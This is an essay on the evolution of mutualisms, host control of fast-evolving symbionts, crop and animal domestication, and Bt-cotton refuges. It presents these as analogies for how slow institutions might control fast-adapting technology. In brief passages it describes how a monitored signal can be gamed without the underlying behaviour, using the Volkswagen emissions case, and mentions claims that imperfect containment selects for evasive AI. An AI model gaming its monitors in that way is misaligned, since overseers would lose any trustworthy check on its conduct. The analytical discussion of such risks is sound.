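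Unequal rewards, or unequal numbers of partners, could shift the advantage in either direction. A slow host with many fast symbionts of its own tended to do well, in line with Damore and Gore. In many-to-many relationships, such as those between plants and root fungi, the faster symbionts did better. Gao and colleagues found unequal shares even between species that evolved at the same speed. The species with the smaller reward for cooperating had more reason to withhold its contribution, so it gained more from the other's.

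All these models describe a species' speed with a single number, but a species can evolve quickly because it has short generations, many mutations or a large population, or because natural selection acts on it strongly. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, examined these causes separately in a model that included chance and rare mutations. Over a short period, their results resembled Bergstrom and Lachmann's. Over a long period, occasional mutations moved the partnership from one settled arrangement to another, and the starting point stopped mattering.

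In that long run, with mutations rare, the strength of selection affected which partner did better, but generation time and mutation rate did not. Weaker selection helped where two accommodating partners would do badly, for example if both made the same nutrient and neither made the other one they needed. Stronger selection helped where two accommodating partners would do well. Selection is weaker on a species that has less at stake. For example, a fox that fails to catch a rabbit misses a meal, but a rabbit that gets caught dies. So in some partnerships the lasting advantage may belong to the partner with less to lose, even if both breed equally fast.

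### Do mutualists really evolve slowly?

The ants that live inside certain tropical plants offer a partial test of these assumptions. The plants provide hollow thorns, stems or leaf stalks as nests, and the ants attack anything that tries to eat the plant. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, sequenced the genomes of seven species of *Pseudomyrmex* ants. Three had independently evolved to live in and defend plants. The other four were generalists, which nest in various places and run away when attacked.

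All three mutualists had accumulated genetic changes faster than their closest generalist relatives, both in genes and in the DNA between them. Short generations can't explain this, because mutualist colonies grow for several years before they produce reproductive ants, while generalist colonies start several times sooner. Estimates of population size showed no consistent difference between mutualists and generalists. Rubin and Moreau suggest that close dependence on a partner may create pressures like those on parasites.

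This complicates a model in which each species has a fixed speed, because the partnership itself may have changed the ants' speed. It doesn't refute the Red King effect, though, because Rubin and Moreau sequenced no plants, so we don't know whether the ants evolve faster or slower than their hosts. Three independent origins are also a small sample, and not every mutualist evolved faster than every generalist. In addition, the rate at which neutral genetic changes build up depends on mutation rate and generation time, the two kinds of speed that made no long-run difference in Veller and colleagues' model. Rapid genetic change is therefore not enough to establish whether a species is in a weaker or stronger bargaining position.

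### How a host can control faster symbionts

How partners divide the benefit matters only if the partnership survives, and fast evolution on one side can destroy it. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, modelled a host and the microbes living in it. A microbe that makes something useful for the host, such as a vitamin, has less energy left for its own growth. If ten unrelated strains share the host and only one helps, the other nine benefit from the healthy host without spending that energy, so they tend to outcompete the helpful strain.

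The difference in speed makes this problem much worse. A human generation lasts about thirty years and gut bacteria reproduce within hours, so unhelpful strains have more than ten thousand generations in which to outgrow helpful ones. As the number of microbial generations per host generation increased in the model, cooperation collapsed across a wide range of conditions, even though it benefited both host and microbes.

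Sharp and Foster then let hosts evolve a way to favour cooperative microbes, as an immune system or selective feeding might. Control burdened the host and reduced the number of microbes, but it usually restored cooperation. It also reversed the effect of speed, so that more microbial generations per host generation made cooperation easier to sustain. A small advantage that the host gives to helpful strains compounds over thousands of microbial generations, just as a small advantage for unhelpful strains did without control.

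Control works only if the host can detect something that reliably goes with cooperation. In one version of the model, microbes could stop cooperating while keeping the trait that the host monitored, and they quickly did so. The control still burdened the host but no longer selected helpful strains, so natural selection stopped favouring it and the partnership collapsed. When Sharp and Foster restored the link between the trait and cooperation, the partnership recovered.

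Control could also disappear because it had worked too well. If no new microbes entered from outside, every remaining strain eventually became cooperative. Hosts that spent resources on control then had no advantage over those that didn't, and control died out. A steady supply of uncooperative microbes from outside kept control useful.

Sharp and Foster looked for traces of host control in bacterial genomes. Many bacteria swim with whip-like flagella, which can help them stay in the gut but also help harmful species reach its lining. Animal immune systems detect flagella through a protein called toll-like receptor 5. Bacteria that live in hosts have tended to lose their flagella and to keep the ability to make butyrate, another trait the immune system monitors. Both patterns fit the model, but the evidence is indirect, because comparing living bacteria cannot rule out every other reason for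 losing a trait that takes a lot of energy.

How much a host needs to control its symbionts depends on how they live. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* (Parkinson and Baums, 2014) reports that in genetic studies of both partners, more than 70 per cent of coral colonies had a single dominant strain of algae. A strain with no rivals in its colony loses less by helping its host.

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, are more pessimistic about partners that cannot live apart. In their model, symbionts compete inside each host, while hosts with helpful symbionts leave more offspring. When mutations are rare, the symbionts evolve to help only if

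*αN > β(2Nm + K)*

Here *N* is the number of hosts, *K* is the number of symbionts in each, *α* is how strongly selection favors hosts with helpful symbionts, *β* is how strongly selection acts against symbionts that help, and *m* is the chance that a host picks up an outside symbiont in each generation. If *α* equals *β* and symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, hosts must outnumber the symbionts in a single host. If a quarter of hosts pick up an outside symbiont in each generation, there must be twice as many hosts. If half of them do, no number of hosts is enough, because symbionts can prosper by spreading to new hosts instead of keeping their own host healthy.

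Faster mutation and turnover among the symbionts shifted the outcome further towards exploitation. Lynch and colleagues criticise Bergstrom and Lachmann's 2003 model for leaving out genetics and chance, but their own model leaves out sanctions. Rival symbionts in the same host all receive the same treatment, so the host cannot favour the helpful ones. Their pessimistic result therefore matches what Sharp and Foster found before they added control. The disagreement is about how many real hosts can tell their symbionts apart.

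Lynch and colleagues also warn against treating dependence as proof of benefit. A host and its partner may become unable to live apart even though the host is no better off than before they met. As with the ozone treaty, nobody can observe what would have happened without the partnership.

### Sanctions and rewards in plants

In a laboratory, biologists can change one partner's contribution and watch how the other responds. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues did this with soybeans and rhizobia, bacteria that live in swellings called nodules on the roots of legumes. Rhizobia take nitrogen from the air and supply it to the plant. Kiers's team replaced the nitrogen in the air around them with argon, an inert gas, so a normally helpful strain supplied almost none. Both treatments used the same strain, so genetic differences between bacteria could not explain the result.

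The team ran the experiment on whole plants, on plants with each half of the root system in different air, and on single nodules. A whole plant without nitrogen might have been too weak to feed its bacteria, but that weakness could not explain differences between two halves of the same plant. Bacteria that the researchers had prevented from contributing reproduced about half as much as bacteria that could contribute. Measurements suggested that the plant had reduced the oxygen supply to their nodules.

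Biologists call such a response a sanction because it follows poor performance, whereas in partner choice an organism selects its partner beforehand. The soybean is well placed to impose sanctions because bacteria inside a nodule depend on the plant for both food and oxygen. This ability took many generations to evolve, but a single plant can use it within days or weeks.

The argon treatment is an extreme case, because few rhizobia in the field supply no nitrogen at all. In 2021 Annet Westhoek and colleagues tested peas with a strain that supplied a moderate amount. When the only alternative was a strain that supplied nothing, the nodules with the moderate strain grew large and healthy. The plant sent them less carbon only when a better strain was also present, and then they stayed small.

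In some partnerships, both the plant and its partner can give more to those that supply more. In 2011 Kiers and another team studied barrel medic, a relative of alfalfa, and three species of fungi that live in its roots. The fungi collect phosphorus from the soil and receive sugar in return. The researchers gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a rare form of carbon, traced that carbon into the fungi, and found that the more helpful species received more of it. They then grew roots and fungus in divided dishes, where they could change the supplies on either side. Roots sent more carbon to fungal threads that had more phosphorus, and the fungus sent more phosphorus to roots that had more sugar.

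Each side therefore rewarded the better supplier. A fungus can connect to several plants and a plant to several fungi, so neither can control the exchange as easily as a soybean can control the bacteria in a nodule. Although the partners rewarded each other in a dish, trade among several plants in soil can still be very unequal. In 2012 Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum together on a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the carbon, but the flax received up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus that the network delivered.

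### Ants that farm fungus

Some ants in the Americas grow fungus for food in underground gardens. Leafcutter ants, the best known of them, feed the fungus on fresh leaves. In 2024 Ted Schultz and colleagues used DNA from 475 fungi and 276 ants to date the start of the partnership to about 66 million years ago, around the time of the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous period. Dust and smoke blocked sunlight and killed plants, which left plenty of dead matter for fungi to grow on. About 27 million years ago one group of these fungi became wholly dependent on ants, probably after its habitat dried out and separated it from wild relatives.

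The ants control how their fungal crop reproduces. A young leafcutter queen carries a pellet of fungus from her mother's nest to start her own garden, so a fungus that weakens its colony reduces its own chances of being passed on. This is close to the strict inheritance that favours cooperation in Lynch and colleagues' model.

The fungus also constrains the ants that farm it. Michael Poulsen and Jacobus Boomsma showed in 2005 that leafcutters fertilize their gardens with droppings that carry chemicals from the fungus they have eaten. These chemicals make the droppings harmful to other strains, so a colony cannot easily switch to a different crop or grow two together. Leafcutters have also lost genes for making arginine, a building block of proteins, which they now get from the fungus. This resembles lock-in because the ants could not give up the crop, even though they steer its reproduction.

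Parasites have proved harder to control than the crop. In 2001 Cameron Currie and Alison Stuart infected the gardens of leafcutter ants with two kinds of mould. Worker ants combed out the spores and cut away infected pieces, and soon cleared a common mould called *Trichoderma*. They worked harder and for longer against *Escovopsis*, a specialist parasite of these gardens, but could not get rid of it. *Escovopsis* has lived off ant gardens for millions of years, so it has had time to adapt to weeding.

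Many of these ants also carry bacteria on their bodies that make antibiotics against *Escovopsis*. The ants evolve slowly, but these bacteria can evolve about as fast as the parasite. But in 2018 Daniel Heine and colleagues found that *Escovopsis* makes chemicals that suppress the protective bacteria, along with one that harms the ants. After tens of millions of years, the ants have not eliminated the parasite, but they still grow their crop.

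### When mutualism breaks down

Some partnerships have not lasted. Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and the caterpillars eat some of the seeds. Several lineages of moth have stopped pollinating but still lay their eggs, so the plant loses seeds to them without being pollinated in return.

People can start the breakdown of a partnership between species without meaning to. In 2015 Dylan Weese and colleagues collected rhizobia, the bacteria that supply clover with nitrogen, from field plots in Michigan, some of which had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. Clover grown with bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to 30 per cent less than clover grown with bacteria from the unfertilised ones. Clover in nitrogen-rich soil needs less from the bacteria, and over two decades the bacteria had evolved to provide less.

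Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, built a model that can explain both stable partnerships and collapses. The host has an ability to discriminate, *α*, and the partner has a net effect on the host, *β*, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. (These are different quantities from the *α* and *β* of Lynch and colleagues.) How often the two interact is given by

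*f = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))*

A host that cannot discriminate interacts equally often with good and bad partners. If *α* is 2, the host interacts at 88 per cent of the maximum rate with a partner whose effect is +1, and at 12 per cent with one whose effect is −1. Discrimination is a burden to the host, as helping is to the partner.

When the partner evolved twenty times as fast as the host, the outcome depended strongly on *α*, the host's initial ability to discriminate. If *α* was above roughly 0.55, even a harmful partner could evolve into a helpful one. If it was low, a helpful partner became harmful before the host could evolve a defence. When the two evolved at similar speeds, the host could sometimes develop the ability along the way. A host that evolved extremely fast lost the ability as soon as a harmful partner became nearly harmless, and the partner then turned harmful again.

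Real hosts seem to have needed this head start. Legumes probably sent more carbon to roots that found more nitrogen even before they housed rhizobia. Yuccas probably dropped poorly pollinated flowers before they depended on moths. In both cases the control evolved for another purpose and happened to suit the new partner.

Gradual change could also cause a sudden collapse in the model. When the partner's cost of helping rose from its standard value of 0.6 to about 0.8, the stable mutualism disappeared and the partner evolved to exploit the host. Lowering the cost again did not restore the partnership, because by then the host had lost much of its ability to discriminate. Raising the host's cost of discrimination from 0.1 to about 0.26 had the same effect. Jäger and colleagues know of no experiment that has looked for such a tipping point. The fertiliser studies fit the idea, but they did not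 test gradual increases or check whether the bacteria recovered after fertilising stopped.

### What carries over to institutions

The logic of commitment applies to people as well as to species. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede, for instance because a legislature has fixed the terms in advance. A regulator that cannot easily relax a rule may have this advantage over a company that needs its approval. The advantage disappears if the company can move to another country, or if both sides start out accommodating and the company is quicker to exploit the other's leniency.

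Slow procedure alone is a poor substitute for commitment, because a company can refuse a bad offer today in the hope of changing the law next year. Veller and colleagues' result also suggests that it matters who has more at stake. A ministry that depends on a single supplier may be slow and still give way first.

Sharp and Foster's condition is easier to apply, since one can ask of any rule whether people could pass the inspectors' measurements without behaving as the inspectors want. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution fully only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had kept the trait that regulators monitored, low emissions in the laboratory, without the clean exhaust on the road that it was supposed to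 indicate. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

The way host controls evolved applies less well to human institutions. Legumes that wasted sugar on useless bacteria left fewer offspring, so better controls spread over many generations. A society cannot rely on this kind of selection, because it may have only one government facing a new technology and may not survive enough failures to learn from them. It was only by luck that legumes and yuccas had suitable controls before their partners arrived, but institutions can deliberate. A legislature can set up inspectors, licences and alternative suppliers before it depends on the technology they are meant to control.

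## What archaeology and genetics show about human control in domestication

Wheat produces a new generation every year and people about every thirty years, so wheat has had about thirty times as many generations to evolve since farming began. Yet it still grows where people plant it and feeds them. Domestication looks like history's clearest case of a slow species steering faster ones, but it counts as steering only if people changed a plant or animal towards something they wanted. Archaeologists and geneticists disagree about how often they did.

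### Does domestication require control?

Melinda Zeder, an archaeologist at the Smithsonian Institution, puts human influence at the centre of domestication. In *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), she describes domestication as a relationship, lasting many generations, in which one organism gains "a significant degree of influence over the reproduction and care" of another to secure a more predictable supply of something it wants. The other organism also benefits, doing better than its relatives outside the relationship. Influence over reproduction is powerful because a herder who decides which rams breed also decides much of what next year's lambs inherit.

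*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people have created, and counts a population as domestic if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. The definition requires neither human control nor intention. By this definition, house sparrows are domestic and bed bugs probably are too, but horses are not, because herds can survive without people.

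Lord and colleagues argue that people never closely controlled many of the species we call domestic. Between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, came to human settlements when farmers began growing rice on dry fields, and it took more than 500 years for chickens to become part of human diets. Measurements of ancient grain suggest that larger grains evolved because seedlings were competing with one another in the fields, rather than because farmers wanted bigger harvests.

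The dog figure is the weakest of this evidence because it describes only the present, and Lord and colleagues themselves warn against inferring how a relationship began from how it works today. The findings on chickens and grain, which do concern origins, suggest that people first changed a place and that animals and plants then adapted to it, but they don't rule out human control later. Zeder would accept much of this, since she has described a route into domestication in which animals first came to settlements to find food.

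Other definitions are broader or narrower. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, compared about fifty published definitions and proposed counting as domestication any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans. That covers garden weeds, birds that have adapted to city noise, and even people. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) requires one species to control another's fitness to gain resources or services. Under this definition, leafcutter ants are domesticators, but the rats in our cellars are not domesticated.

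In 2026, in the journal that had published Spengler and colleagues' proposal, Kosovsky and two colleagues objected that the proposed definition removed the distinction between domesticated species and species that merely live alongside people. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, agreed that it largely did, and criticised Lord and colleagues' scheme as too complicated.

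Spengler and Oliveira's best objection concerns house cats, which Lord and colleagues class as domestic in their original Eurasian range because they found no self-sustaining population there away from people. In one Mediterranean forest, cameras that ran for 4,000 nights recorded cats only at working farms. But Spengler remembers often seeing cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, where they are now rare because coyotes have returned. On Lord and colleagues' definition, protecting coyotes could make cats domestic without any change in the cats. Lord and colleagues accept that a population's status can depend on its surroundings in this way. Spengler and Oliveira also object that the scheme excludes body lice, but this is a misreading, since it excludes only head lice, which need human hair and not human clothes.

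This dispute cannot settle whether people steered these species. That depends on how traits changed, how fast, and whether anyone was choosing.

### How slowly crops changed

When wild wheat and barley ripen, the rachis, the stalk that holds the grains together, breaks apart and scatters the seeds. In a few plants, a mutation keeps the rachis tough. Those plants spread their seeds poorly in the wild, but a farmer with a sickle collects more of their grain and so sows more of it the next year.

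In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies reported trials in which they harvested wild wheat as early farmers might have done. They estimated a selection coefficient as high as 0.6, which means that plants with brittle ears would leave 60 per cent fewer offspring than plants with tough ones. At that rate farmers could have produced a crop with tough ears within a few decades, perhaps without trying to. Ancient plant remains suggest a much slower change. Allaby, Fuller and Kitchen (2014), in *The limits of selection under plant domestication*, report that estimates from such remains are as low as 0.003 and that the traits of domesticated crops spread over about 3,000 years in the archaeological record.

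A short calculation shows that these last two figures agree well. Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so the ratio of tough to brittle plants grows each year by a factor of about 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the selection coefficient. To go from 1 per cent tough plants to 99 per cent, the ratio has to grow 9,801-fold. That takes 10 years if *s* is 0.6 and about 3,060 years if *s* is 0.003. With the weaker selection, the share of tough plants would rise by at most about two percentage points in thirty years, which is too slow for any farmer to have noticed, let alone planned.

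The low estimates are averages, however. Farmers may have selected strongly at times while pollen from wild plants reversed much of the resulting change, and the combined result would look like weak selection.

Some archaeologists still argue that domestication was faster and more deliberate. Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher argue that people in one small part of the Near East knowingly domesticated several crops together. Fuller, Denham and colleagues, in *Progress in domestication research*, argue that the process was slow and followed several paths across whole landscapes. Spengler and colleagues think the evidence for slow change is strong for early cereals but far from sufficient for crops in general. Many long-lived crops, such as fruit trees, may have arisen from a single cross between two kinds of plant. A grower could then copy the new tree exactly by taking cuttings, without interference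 from wild pollen.

### The cost of changing many traits at once

Farmers could also change only so much at once. Selection works because some plants fail to reproduce, and a community that loses too many plants goes hungry. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane noted in 1957 that such losses limit how many traits breeders can select for at the same time.

Allaby and colleagues simulated the losses from selection in populations of 1,000 plants. Each plant had a number of loci, or places in its genome, where a new variant suited cultivation better than the old one. Each locus with the old variant reduced the plant's chance of survival by a proportion *s*. In the more cautious version, the surviving population could grow by at most half each generation.

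At the start nearly every plant has the old variant at all *n* loci, so its chance of survival is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The population can keep up its numbers only if

*1.5 × (1 − s)^n ≥ 1*

This allows about 80 loci if *s* is 0.005, but only one if *s* is 0.3. The simulations gave almost the same results, with a maximum of 80 to 83 loci at the lower value. In most cases, adding one to five loci at the limit took a population from certain survival to certain extinction.

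Allaby and colleagues judged that farmers would not think a crop worth cultivating if its population fell below about 60 to 70 per cent of its original size, long before it became extinct. On that basis, they put the maximum number of loci under selection at 50 to 100. Geneticists have linked between 27 and 70 loci to domestication traits in wheat, and 36 appear to have been under selection in sunflowers. These figures fit the limit, although one estimate for maize was as high as 1,200.

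Many loci can affect one trait, so there are fewer traits than loci. Only one or a few loci determine whether an ear of grain breaks apart, while many contribute to seed size. Still, farmers could change one trait quickly but could change many only slowly. In the simulations, a population with one locus under strong selection (*s* = 0.3) could tolerate only four to six others under weak selection (*s* = 0.01).

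### Herds with open borders

*The story of animal domestication retold*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a review of research on large herbivores that found intentional breeding and genetic isolation less important than scientists had traditionally thought. Larson (2014) presents a model of how people could have domesticated animals without deliberately selecting them. Herders might still have had more control over mating than farmers had over wind-blown pollen, because they could see their animals mate.

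Pigs show how little control herders could have over mating. The ancestors of western Europe's pigs came from the Near East, but they interbred so much with European wild boar that almost none of their original ancestry remains. Yet they did not turn back into wild boar. In 2015 Laurent Frantz and colleagues found signs in pig genomes that people had kept favouring certain traits, which counteracted the effect of this interbreeding. Herders seem to have had a lasting influence on pigs' traits without deciding which pigs mated.

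### The Russian farm foxes

With full control of breeding, people can change animals much faster. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who had worked with him from the start, continued the experiment after he died in 1985.

Every month, testers offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were old enough to breed, the team selected them for tameness alone, usually choosing no more than 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. The foxes lived in cages and had little contact with people between tests. Nobody trained them, so differences in tameness were more likely to reflect their genes.

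By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the testers like puppies. Such pups made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after forty years. Some foxes also had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, which the team had not selected for. Belyaev and others saw these changes as evidence for a domestication syndrome, a set of traits that tend to accompany tameness in domesticated animals.

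In 2020 Lord, Larson and two colleagues challenged this interpretation in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the Siberian foxes back to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of the Canadian foxes were already friendly, and some had white patches. The foxes Belyaev started with were therefore not wild, and at least some of the supposed side effects of tameness may be older than his experiment.

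A reply, *Defining the domestication syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics' test was too restrictive. It holds that a syndrome exists but includes only a small core of traits. It also agrees that there is little evidence that the cause is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits.

Breeding still made the foxes much tamer within a few years. The team could decide which foxes left descendants, much as a soybean cuts off oxygen to unhelpful bacteria. It also tested tameness directly, so a fox could not pass without being tame. But the founders came from stock that had spent more than half a century in captivity, so the experiment does not show how long the same change would take in wild foxes. It is even weaker evidence about the first dogs, because the people living near them had no cages or monthly tests.

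### What domestication did to people

Farming gave people more food, but it also changed them in ways they had not chosen. According to Lord and colleagues, farmers ate more carbohydrates, had worse teeth and lacked some vitamins and minerals. Livestock exposed them to new diseases. Measles, which probably came from the cattle virus rinderpest, infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived in the 1960s.

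In 2020 Ariane Düx and colleagues estimated that the measles virus may have separated from the cattle virus rinderpest as early as the sixth century BC, about when cities large enough to keep measles circulating were appearing. By then people had kept cattle for roughly eight thousand years. The first herders could not have foreseen that keeping cattle would lead to a human disease, and by the time it appeared whole societies depended on the animals, which makes cattle domestication an unusually long example of Collingridge's dilemma.

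These harms make it hard to say whether domestication was a mutualism. In evolutionary terms, a species gains if it leaves more descendants, and farming populations grew enormously. Lord and colleagues caution that less obvious losses could cancel such a gain. Even if they did not, perhaps no farming community was trying to produce a larger population of less healthy people.

It's harder still to prove coevolution, in which people and a domesticated species each evolve in response to changes in the other. Most people lose the ability to digest milk sugar after childhood, but in some populations with a long history of herding, many adults keep it, a trait called lactase persistence. The trait may have evolved in response to keeping cattle and camels, but that wouldn't prove coevolution, because people could have evolved it from drinking milk whether or not the animals had changed. Drinking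 milk may not fully explain the trait. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues found that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the trait became common, and argued that it spread mainly because famine and disease made undigested milk more dangerous.

Ten thousand years is only about 330 human generations, which leaves little time for selection to produce a clear signal. Experts disagree even about one of the best-known examples, some people's extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Spengler and colleagues regard increased amylase in some farming populations as one of the few clear remaining cases of adaptation to crops. Lord and colleagues cite research that dates selection for the extra copies to hundreds of thousands of years before farming.

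### When crops and animals become feral

Domesticated species can also escape human control and form feral populations, which reproduce without people managing them. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways this happens. Animals may escape, or people may release them to be hunted later. Crops may cross with wild relatives or other crops, and their offspring may spread as weeds. Of 23 domesticated plants that became weedy or invasive, about half did so through such crosses. Crop genes can also spread into plants that remain mostly wild, and researchers have found genes from 23 of the world's 25 most important domesticated plants in wild populations.

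Weedy rice has regained the ability to shed its seeds, a trait that early farmers' harvests had gradually removed. Cultivated rice keeps its seeds until harvest, partly because of a variant of a gene called *sh4*. Weedy rice drops them in the field, where they sprout the following year. In Southeast Asia, some weedy rice got the wild version of *sh4* back by crossing with wild rice. Weedy rice in the United States still has the cultivated version but sheds its seeds because of changes elsewhere in the genome, which differ between its two main groups. Natural selection restored shedding there without reversing the original genetic change, so controlling a single gene would not have prevented it.

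Feral animals don't simply return to the wild form either. Domestic mammals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and many studies have found no increase in brain size in feral populations. Dingoes are an exception. They descend from domestic dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago, and their brains are larger than those of domestic dogs of similar size. They may have had more time to evolve than other feral populations. Comparisons between feral and domestic animals are uncertain, however, because researchers often have to use domestic animals that are not the feral population's ancestors.

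Regaining control of a feral species can be expensive. Free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States, and large populations survive intensive culling. Maize, by contrast, hardly ever becomes feral, because its kernels stay on the cob inside a husk and someone has to separate and sow them. Human control lasts longest when a species has lost the ability to reproduce without people. But people who live on maize also depend on it, since they have to plant it every year.

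### Farmers and free riders

Farmers also have to deal with one another to benefit from a crop, because anyone can eat what a neighbour has grown. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues used a simulation to study this problem in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026). Their agents were computer programs that learned by trial and error which actions brought the most food. The agents lived on a grid of 900 squares with three kinds of plant: a nutritious but uncommon one, a useless weed that crowded it out, and a less nutritious one that grew at random. They could remove weeds and carry seeds and water, but nobody programmed them to farm. Each agent learned separately over a million rounds, each about 25 simulated years long.

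Small groups of agents invented farming if wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. They cleared weeds around the nutritious plant in summer, spread water and the plant's seeds in winter, and moved around less. Farming did not take hold in groups of more than about five, because some agents ate the crop without doing the work. The limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one round to the next.

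Larger groups could farm when Hamon and colleagues allowed successful agents to multiply. An agent that collected enough food produced a copy with the same learned behaviour, and one that collected too little died. The population grew to a maximum of 32, a limit set by the available computing power. This process is closer to natural selection than to social learning, as Hamon and colleagues call it, because no agent watches or teaches another. The agents also had no way to agree on rules about who could harvest what. The simulation is therefore better evidence that free riders can prevent farming than it is of how real villages stopped them.

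The simulated agents also became locked into farming. Those that took it up when wild food was scarce kept farming when wild food became plentiful again. In a simpler mathematical version without learning, agents eventually went back to foraging, but only once wild food was more plentiful than when they had stopped foraging. The plants in the simulation could not evolve, so it models the adoption of farming, not the domestication of a crop.

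### Influence, selection and steering

The archaeological evidence suggests that people influenced the earliest stages of domestication without a plan. Rice fields could attract junglefowl, and harvesting with sickles could favour wheat with tough ears, whether or not anyone wanted those results. The pig genomes support the stronger claim that people consistently favoured some traits over many generations, but we cannot tell from them whether herders had a particular kind of pig in mind. The fox experiment is evidence of steering in the full sense, because the team chose its aim in advance, selected the parents and could compare the results with farm foxes that nobody had bred for tameness.

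Even when breeders have complete control over breeding, they reliably get only the traits they select. Dog breeders who wanted unusual body shapes created some breeds that rarely have healthy pups without a vet's help. Plant breeders made lupins tastier for livestock, which left the plants with less protection against insects. Broiler chickens put on meat very quickly but have trouble reproducing unless farmers carefully manage their feed.

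## Field trials of slow rules against fast-adapting pests and bacteria

A government can influence which moths survive in a cotton field and which bacteria survive in a chicken's gut by regulating what farmers plant and what they put in animal feed. It can't choose which individuals reproduce, as a breeder does. These rules take years to change, while moths can go through several generations in a summer and bacteria through several in a day. Countries adopted different rules, or similar rules at different times, so we can compare the results.

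If an insecticide or antibiotic kills most of its targets but not all, and the survivors lived because of an inherited trait, that trait will be more common in the next generation. Biologists often say that incomplete suppression selects for resistance, and some writers expect imperfect containment to select for evasive AI in the same way. But the condition about inherited traits is important, because one of the best defences against resistance is to let some of the pests live.

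### How a refuge slows resistance

The soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, makes proteins that kill certain insects but don't harm people. Cotton engineered to make these proteins is especially useful against the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars feed inside the cotton boll, where sprays hardly reach them. By 2019, Bt cotton made up 77 per cent of the cotton planted worldwide (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*).

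A refuge is an area of ordinary cotton, planted near the Bt cotton, where susceptible insects can survive. It helps because resistance to the most widely used Bt protein, Cry1Ac, is recessive, so a caterpillar survives on Bt cotton only if it inherits a resistant copy of a gene from each parent. If 1 per cent of the copies in a district are resistant, about one caterpillar in 10,000 has two resistant copies and can survive on Bt cotton.

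Suppose a district has a million caterpillars, and 100 of them carry the two copies of a resistance gene needed to survive on Bt cotton. If the whole district grows Bt cotton, only those 100 survive. They can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant. If 5 per cent of the land is instead a refuge of ordinary cotton, and the caterpillars are spread evenly, about 50,000 survive in the refuge and 95 on the Bt cotton. A resistant moth will then almost certainly mate with a moth from the refuge, and most of their offspring will have only one copy of the gene and die if they hatch on Bt cotton.

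The table continues this example over later generations, assuming that moths mate at random.

| Share of ordinary cotton | Resistant copies after one generation | Generations until more than half are resistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.19% | 9 |
| 20% | 1.04% | 30 |

The pink bollworm has three or four generations a year in the Yangtze region, according to *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China*. At that rate, the smaller refuge would delay resistance for two or three years and the larger one for eight to ten.

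A large enough refuge of ordinary cotton can reduce resistance, not just delay it, because resistant insects tend to do worse than others on ordinary cotton and many of them still die on Bt cotton. Suppose that one in ten resistant caterpillars survives on Bt cotton and six in ten on ordinary cotton, while susceptible caterpillars all die on Bt cotton and all survive on ordinary cotton. If a quarter of the land is ordinary cotton, 225 of every 1,000 resistant caterpillars survive, compared with 250 of every 1,000 susceptible ones, so resistance declines. If only 5 per cent is ordinary cotton, 125 of every 1,000 resistant caterpillars survive, compared with 50 of every 1,000 susceptible ones, so resistance spreads.

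The toxin also has to be strong enough to kill caterpillars with one resistant copy of the gene, which are about 200 times as common at the start as those with two. If they survived, the share of resistant copies in the district with the 5 per cent refuge would rise from 1 per cent to more than 14 per cent in one generation. Caterpillars that survive in the refuge do so because of where they hatched, not because of their genes.

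### Pink bollworm in Arizona, India and China

Farmers in Arizona began growing Bt cotton in 1996. The Environmental Protection Agency required them to plant at least 5 per cent of each Bt field with ordinary cotton as a refuge. They complied in 70 to 100 per cent of fields, depending on the region, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*. Many planted one row of ordinary cotton for every six to ten rows of Bt cotton. Across the state, ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the total every year until 2005, far above the minimum, and the pink bollworm remained susceptible to Bt.

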